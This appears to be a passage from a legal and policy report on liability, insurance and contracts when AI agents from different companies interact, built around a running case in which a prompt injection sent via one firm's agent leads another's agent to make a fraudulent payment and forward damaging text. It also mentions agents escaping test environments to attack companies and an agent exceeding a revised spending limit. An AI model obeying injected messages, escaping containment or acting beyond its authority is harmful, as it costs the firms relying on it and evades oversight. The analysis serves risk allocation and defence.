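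The boundaries between these policies are less clear than the table suggests. Li, an actuary, counts it as a cyber loss when an agent leaks its own credentials, and as a professional liability loss when an agent sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. According to the insurer Chubb, a single incident often triggers several policies, and disputes then arise over which one should pay.

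Cyber insurance policies generally require a security event, such as unauthorised access, before they pay. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) considers a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security holes. The agent exploits one of them, moves through connected systems and exposes private data. The company has suffered a loss, but the policy may not apply because the agent had permission to be in the network.

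A and C have easier insurance claims, because an attacker broke into A's agent and hostile instructions damaged C's systems. B's claim is more doubtful because its agent used its own valid permissions to make the payment, so B's insurer could argue that nobody broke into B.

B might do better under its crime policy, although courts have disagreed about whether such policies cover similar frauds on people. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court held that computer fraud insurance covered transfers that employees made after receiving emails disguised as coming from the company's president. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), another appeals court rejected a claim over a fake change of a supplier's bank details, because the email was only one step in the fraud. B can argue that its case is closer to computer fraud than either of these, since the false message acted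 on a computer and no employee made a decision in between. But some policies cover deception only if it fools an employee, which an AI agent is not, and they often have a much lower limit for this kind of fraud.

### What the AI exclusions say

A policy that does not mention AI may still cover losses involving it. Insurers call this silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) sets out their wording. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate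 cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI broadly. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines it as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text and code. The language models behind all three companies' agents fit that definition. These exclusions would probably change little in the running case, because general liability insurance was already unlikely to cover corrupted data or a fraudulent payment. They would matter far more if a hostile message led a warehouse agent to injure someone.

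Professional liability policies can contain a much wider exclusion. Hopkins's talk to insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), presented a specimen that excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". It also excludes claims arising from a policyholder's failure to detect content that a third party created with AI, or from any product or service that incorporates AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a similar exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for professional liability, directors' and officers' liability, and fiduciary liability policies.

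If A's professional liability policy contained this exclusion, it would probably not cover either B's or C's claim, because A's product is an AI agent. B could lose cover even if it used no AI itself, because the exclusion also applies to harm from another company's agent. A business that does not use agents should therefore still check its policies.

How common these exclusions are is less clear. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks. An insurer that gets approval does not have to use the exclusion. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from discussing exclusions to using them. But in July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk,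 told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, said there was not yet a leading case on how courts would interpret them.

Erin Kenneally is more pessimistic. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells evidence that insurers can use to price AI risk, so she benefits if insurers think they lack that evidence. Her claim is still plausible outside cyber insurance. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* finds sweeping exclusions in professional liability and crime policies, among others, while cyber policies still cover AI-related attacks. This is better for C than for A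 or B, because C needs cyber cover for its own repairs.

Some insurers sell separate AI liability cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that these policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Even the smallest limit exceeds the losses in the running case, but A would need to check that the policy covers a customer's fraudulent payment as well as more familiar AI failures such as false output.

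### Merck, NotPetya and war exclusions

An insurer might also refuse to pay because a government was behind the attack. The drugmaker Merck fought that argument after the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which spread much as the attack in the running case did. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (*Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2023), attackers got into a Ukrainian company's accounting software and sent its customers malicious updates. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total. Carrier Management (2023) reported that Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion.

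Merck claimed under property policies that covered all risks except listed ones and expressly counted corrupted data as physical damage. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for the attack. The Appellate Division held that the exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to an attack that reached Merck through accounting software. The court did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible. It also applied the general rules that an insurer must prove an exclusion applies and that courts read exclusions narrowly.

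The remaining insurers appealed, but the parties agreed to end the case, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey dismissed the appeals without ruling on them (*Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2024). The lower court's decision therefore settles how New Jersey courts below the Supreme Court read an older property insurance exclusion, but not what newer cyber policies cover. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude at least some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, using wording written for that purpose.

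In the running case, nobody finds the attacker, so an insurer would struggle to prove that a government was involved. *Merck* may be more useful to policyholders in disputes over AI. It gives them a good argument that insurers should clearly exclude any new kind of loss they don't want to cover. That argument is weaker against the absolute AI exclusion, which is quite clear.

### How insurers reacted to the 2026 agent breaches

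After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing their cyber policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, found that most were clarifying how existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" and said it would still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

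Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which an insurer might not regard as a cyber event. The other would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once.

Insurers have little claims history for pricing either risk. Li says thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour also make pricing difficult. Kenneally says standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers may not learn much about a company's agents from their usual security questions.

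Simultaneous losses would be hard to insure even with good data. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely have to pay more than $20 million in a year. If all 1,000 companies use the same agent and one flaw hits them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $1 billion in the other. It would have to keep far more money in reserve or charge much higher premiums. Insurers can protect themselves against floods by covering companies in different places, but this does not help when companies on every continent use the same software.

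Claims Journal puts the entire cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share-offering prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The prospectus also discloses that Anthropic has given some indemnities without a cap. After a very large incident, those indemnities would be worth only as much as Anthropic could pay.

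A much smaller company such as A could reach that point sooner. If 50 of its customers had incidents like the one in the running case, the losses would total about $75 million, well above the largest standalone limit that PYMNTS reports. A could then become insolvent, as P did. If it did, C could pursue only B, for the full $600,000 under joint and several liability or for $180,000 under several liability.

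## Assigning responsibility before agents are connected

B could have settled most of these disputes before its agent exchanged any messages with A's. At that stage, neither company knows which of them will suffer a loss, so both have some reason to agree on fair terms. After an attack, each can see which terms would cost it money.

A useful test for any term is who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this test from the economics of accident law and adds that when several parties could each reduce a risk, one with nothing to lose will invest too little in reducing it. The $900,000 payment was cheapest for B to stop, and the hostile message was cheapest for A to stop before it went out. A good agreement therefore leaves both with something to pay if harm occurs.

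### Decisions inside the company

B should first work out which governance tier it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs a whole system when a customer or supplier has connected its own agent without saying so. B should ask A which outside agents and tools its agent deals with. Asking takes little effort, though A may not want to name its suppliers. If no common rules bind all the parties, B should plan as if it were in the open environment and distrust whatever its agent receives. An unrecognised agent in B's logs is a sign that B misidentified its tier.

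B then lists everything its agent could do in response to a message from A's agent, including things nobody intends it to do. For each item, B notes the largest possible loss and whether it could undo the action. B can easily correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't recall text that its agent has forwarded to C, or recover a payment without someone else's help. The list takes staff time, goes out of date whenever the agent gets a new tool, and fails if the agent does something that isn't on it.

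The list shows which permissions to remove. A delivery message should only be able to update a delivery record. B could also require an employee to approve any payment that goes to a new payee or exceeds $5,000. At 20 approvals a week and ten minutes each, this would take about 173 hours a year, or $10,400 at $60 an hour. The rule would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $900,000 loss by about 1.2 percentage points. Approvals that take two seconds suggest that nobody is reading the requests.

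Limits also have to apply when the agent commits. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly lets its procurement agent spend $20,000 and later corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only when negotiations began, days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again before every commitment would have prevented this but added a short delay.

### Decisions to make with the other company

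The remaining choices need the other company's agreement.

| Choice | Reason for it | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps signed logs of the messages it sends and receives | Both have matching evidence | Storage, and privacy duties if messages contain personal data | The two logs disagree in a test |
| Whoever suspects a compromise warns the other within four hours | The other company can look for stored copies of the attack | False alarms, and fear that a warning will look like a confession | A company learns of an incident from its own losses |
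| Either company may disconnect the other at once | Cutting the link is faster than finding out what happened | Orders stop, and a company could misuse the threat in a quarrel over prices | The other agent's credentials still work after disconnection |
| Each company pays for the harm it could have prevented most cheaply | Both have a reason to take precautions | Insurance, higher prices and a longer negotiation | The liability cap is far below the loss the connection could cause |

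Four hours is much too slow to stop agents that forward messages in seconds, so B's software should cut the link automatically if A's agent sends anything outside the agreed format. The notice is for later steps, such as checking memory files and warning C.

Reid and colleagues recommend several other terms for an agreement between companies whose agents interact. The companies should define words such as "authorise" and "place order", because two agents can use the same field name but act on different meanings. They should write a joint incident plan, which could assign someone to preserve the evidence before repairs begin. For high-value commitments, they should name an arbitrator, specify what counts as evidence and allow a period for cancellation. A cancellation period might have saved B's money if the bank had also held the payment, but it would not have helped C, because nobody can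 cancel a message that an agent has already read.

They also recommend joint tests in which one participant's agent is deliberately compromised. Testing each agent alone can't reliably show whether an attack will spread. If A, B and C had run a joint test, they would probably have seen B's agent pay and forward the message. The companies would have to build a safe copy of the connection and repeat the test after major changes, which is a lot of work for a contract worth $200,000 a year. It would be less work for B to test its agent against a simulation of A's, though B might guess wrong about how A's agent behaves.

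### A and B's contract, rewritten

The table sets out clauses that A and B could have signed. A real contract would need more detail.

| Clause | Gap it closes in the running case |
|---|---|
| 1. A's agent will send only an order number, a delivery status and a date. If it sends anything else that causes harm, A will compensate B, even if A was careful. | B no longer has to argue that a prompt injection is a "software routine", or prove that A was careless |
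| 2. B will treat messages from A's agent as untrusted. B's agent will not pay anyone, or forward text to another company, because of such a message. | B's duty to control its own agent is explicit |
| 3. Both companies will keep signed message logs for two years and share the relevant parts within five working days of an incident. B may show them to anyone the incident harmed. | B gets A's evidence without a court order, and C can get it from B |
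| 4. A company that suspects a compromise will warn the other within four hours, and either may disconnect. A warning is not an admission of fault. | A has less reason to stay silent |
| 5. A answers for the tools its agent uses. If both companies broke this agreement, they will divide the loss according to fault. | P's insolvency becomes A's problem |
| 6. The $200,000 cap does not apply to harm under clause 1, including what B has to pay others because the harm spread. The cap for such harm is $2 million. | B can recover more than a small part of its loss |
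| 7. An arbitrator with technical knowledge will settle disputes, and may assume that missing logs would have hurt the company that lost them. | A gains nothing by deleting its records |

If both companies had kept clauses 1 and 2, none of the losses would have happened. If both broke them, and B compensated C and the customer in full, A would be responsible for its own 50% of the fault and P's 20%. It would owe B $1,051,050: $630,000 for the fraudulent payment, $420,000 towards C's repairs and $1,050 towards the customer's photographs. B would bear the other $450,450. Under the old contract, A's cap would have limited B's contract claim to $200,000.

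A would reasonably object that it is accepting a risk worth ten times its annual fee, and it would probably raise its price or ask B to accept a lower cap. The higher cap also protects B only up to what A can pay. If A insures itself for $2 million in total and has 50 customers with the same clause, one fault could lead to claims worth many times that amount. B should ask to see the policy and check whether other customers' claims would reduce the limit.

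Indemnities can pass C's loss along the chain. B promises to cover C, A promises to cover B, and P promises to cover A. This works only if the caps on the indemnities match, because otherwise B may have to pay C more than it can recover from A. P's promise is worthless, so A would have done better to choose a plug-in maker with insurance.

B needs similar clauses with C, including a promise about the messages that B's own agent sends. Otherwise C still has to search its contract for something else B promised. A could also let B's suppliers enforce clause 1 directly, up to the cap. C could then sue A for its loss, but C would have promised A nothing in return, and A would be wary of claims from companies it has never vetted.

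Software can enforce some of these terms. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which two parties sign a contract written in formal logic, and a third party they both trust runs a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate lets an action through only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the contract permits it. It would block a payment to an unlisted supplier even if an attacker had deceived B's agent. But the gate cannot correct terms that are too broad, and contract terms are difficult to write in formal logic. The work so far covers one agent under one contract.

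### Common rulebooks

A and C could sign a contract with each other, but fifty companies would need 1,225 contracts to cover every pair. With a common rulebook, each company would sign once.

Courts have long accepted that this can work. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), two yacht owners had each promised a sailing club to follow its racing rules, and one yacht sank the other. The House of Lords held that the owners had a contract with each other, although each had dealt only with the club. The rules required the owner at fault to pay for all the damage, and that promise overrode a statute limiting his liability. If A, B and C had all signed such rules, C could have claimed the $600,000 from A in contract.

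Card networks show how a rulebook can divide losses without a trial. In October 2015, the major networks in the United States changed their rules so that the loss from most counterfeit card fraud in shops generally fell on whichever side, the shop's or the issuing bank's, had not adopted chip technology. Nobody had to calculate percentages of fault, because it was easy to check who had adopted chips.

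An agent network could similarly charge the loss to any company whose agent sent or acted on text outside the agreed format. In the running case, A's agent sent such text and B's agent acted on it, so the rulebook would also need a fixed split for cases where both companies broke the rule. An equal split would cost B more than its 30% share of the fault, but the companies might accept that to avoid paying experts.

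A company can also lose rights under a rulebook, as the banks did in the Schnucks case. C might gain a small fixed payment but give up a claim for its full loss, so it should read the compensation rules before it joins.

The simplest rule would be for each company to bear its own losses, as companies working on offshore oil platforms often agree to do. C would claim on its cyber insurance and nobody would argue about fault. But A, which could have stopped the message cheaply, would pay nothing towards C's repairs.

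A marketplace operator writes rules that every participant has to accept, and it can enforce a message format, suspend an agent and hold deposits. This would suit small companies that can't negotiate with everyone they deal with. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes strict entry conditions for such a market. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner, and agents doing high-risk work would put up a bond. An independent AI overseer could award the bond to a victim after finding that the agent's actions were malicious or negligent.

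The paper is mainly about the danger that many connected agents could become far more capable than any one of them, but the same conditions would help someone in C's position. I'd be wary of letting an AI overseer decide who was negligent, since models still give inconsistent answers about which step caused a failure. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that safer agents may lose business because their checks make them slower and more expensive, and that powerful interests could take control of the market's central systems. A marketplace operator could also simply exclude its own liability in the small print.

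### Compulsory logs, identity and registration

Some scholars want legislators to act because companies will still harm each other when they have no agreement in place. Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, which company built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She would also require a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer, because even a perfect record is little use if nobody can trace the agents in it.

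Compulsory logging does well on the cheapest-prevention test because A can record what its agent sends at little cost, while C may be unable to reconstruct it at all. The proposal would be more useful if the record named the deployer as well as the developer, because B set its own payment permissions. It should also give injured outsiders such as C a right to see the log, since C has no contract with A. Privacy law would limit how long companies could keep messages containing customers' addresses.

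In the running case, everyone knows who ran each agent, so identity rules would add little. They would matter if B's agent had found company D in a directory and D had then vanished. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposed US law, the AI AGENT Act, that would have NIST identify standards for authenticating agents to online platforms.

Registration would go further. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, presents registration and identification of autonomous agents as basic legal infrastructure, and AI Frontiers published similar proposals after a workshop in August 2026. Two schemes work out the idea in very different ways:

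- Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a voluntary register with three levels. The lowest gives an agent an identifier. The middle one records attributes such as who is responsible for the agent, and offers legal protections as an incentive to join. The highest requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for victims, and a contract for resolving disputes. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk.
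- Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want governments to make registration compulsory for agents that take consequential actions. Each agent would be tied to a legally responsible person or company and to signed terms in a form that software can check. Before an agent acted, every party's system would compare the action with those terms, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person.

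A bond would help most with P. A $300,300 bond would have covered P's 20% share of the three losses. But P published a plug-in, not an agent, so Werbach's register would have to include tool makers. A voluntary register may also attract mainly careful companies.

The scheme from Blycha and colleagues might have prevented the payment if B's signed terms were narrow enough. But it would require far more of every business, including those whose agents only order stationery. It also depends on protocols that a single company, Nooriam, developed and now maintains. The scheme's benefits grow with the share of agents that register, so the first companies to join would bear most of the burden and get the least protection.

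### Joint liability, proportional fault or a presumption

Srinivasan's third proposal is a clear rule for dividing liability when agents from several developers combine without a person choosing to combine them. She suggests that legislators choose joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

In the running case, proportional fault does worst on the test because it leaves C to bear P's share of the loss, even though C could have done nothing about the plug-in. Joint and several liability shifts that share to A and B, and gives A a reason to choose a plug-in maker that is secure and insured.

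The presumption that the coordinating agent's developer answers first makes most sense when that agent picks its own partners. The developer can build in a check on unknown agents once, which is cheaper than leaving every customer to do it. The presumption fits the running case poorly because B's purchasing agent is the closest thing to a coordinator, so its developer would have to answer first for a message that A allowed to go out.

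Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how jurors might behave under such rules. They gave 199 Americans two of four invented cases, including one about lost data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault.

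At first, 36% of participants put some blame on the AI. When they had to move that blame elsewhere, the victim's or user's share rose in 73% of the affected answers. Some of these shares would rise if everyone's grew in proportion, but in 27% of the answers the victim's or user's share grew by more than that. Nguyen and colleagues therefore favour joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that the victim can still collect from the company if jurors shift blame to a user who has no money.

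One worry is that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the final stage, most participants learned about a rule under which a small change in percentages can greatly change who pays. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small. For joint and several liability, the estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise.

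The proposal would help C more than B. When B brings its own claim, it is both the victim and the user of an agent, so jurors who want to blame the agent may blame B instead. Joint liability would not protect B from being assigned a larger share of the fault as the victim.

American legislators have precedents for either approach. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability in negligence cases but make exceptions for some pollution claims, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar exception for generative AI. By contrast, a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

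### Making agents themselves answerable

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that tracing agents to people, which it calls thin identity, will solve only a small share of the problems. It also calls for "thick" identity, which would pick out individual agents with stable goals so that the law could hold the agents themselves accountable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* compares the problem to the one that led to the corporation, a registered name that has assets and can be sued. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced a plan for Delaware to test a similar entity under a regulator's supervision. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so the article is advocacy by one of the plan's sponsors.

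An entity with real assets could pay C. But a penalty changes behaviour only if the decision-maker takes it into account. The attacker's text replaced B's instructions, so the threat of losing money would probably not have stopped B's agent. B's managers would also have less reason to take precautions if the agent's own small fund were the only money at risk.

### Leaving the matter to existing law

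Existing law contains most of the liability rules that reformers want. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that tort law has long divided losses among several parties through joint and several liability, comparative fault and contribution. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce calls English law a "well-developed flexible common law system" (quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026) and expects English courts to adapt existing doctrines gradually, by analogy (A&O Shearman, *AI liability*). Legislating now, while few companies connect their agents and no court has decided a case, could also lock in the wrong rule.

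The Taskforce's statement is weaker support for this view than it may seem. As Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes, it explains how existing principles apply and does not propose reforms. Those principles could settle every question of liability and still leave C with a $600,000 bill. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uncertain whether existing liability rules can cope, partly because harms are hard to trace and responsibility is spread over many companies.

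Industry could fill some of the gaps itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that good industry practice can prevent rigid regulation and sometimes protect a company from liability, as it did for eBay and YouTube in intellectual property disputes. This gives A a reason to adopt the fixed message format before anyone requires it to, but much less reason to keep detailed logs for C's benefit.

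Courts could also change how they use evidence without changing who is liable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest examining what an AI system was working towards, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then drawing a graph of how people, companies and systems affected each other. A judge could use that graph to assess the developer's and deployer's fault under ordinary negligence law. For C, most of the graph would depend on A's and B's records, which existing law rarely requires them to create. Compulsory logging is the easiest of these reforms to defend because C would need the logs whichever liability rule a court applied.
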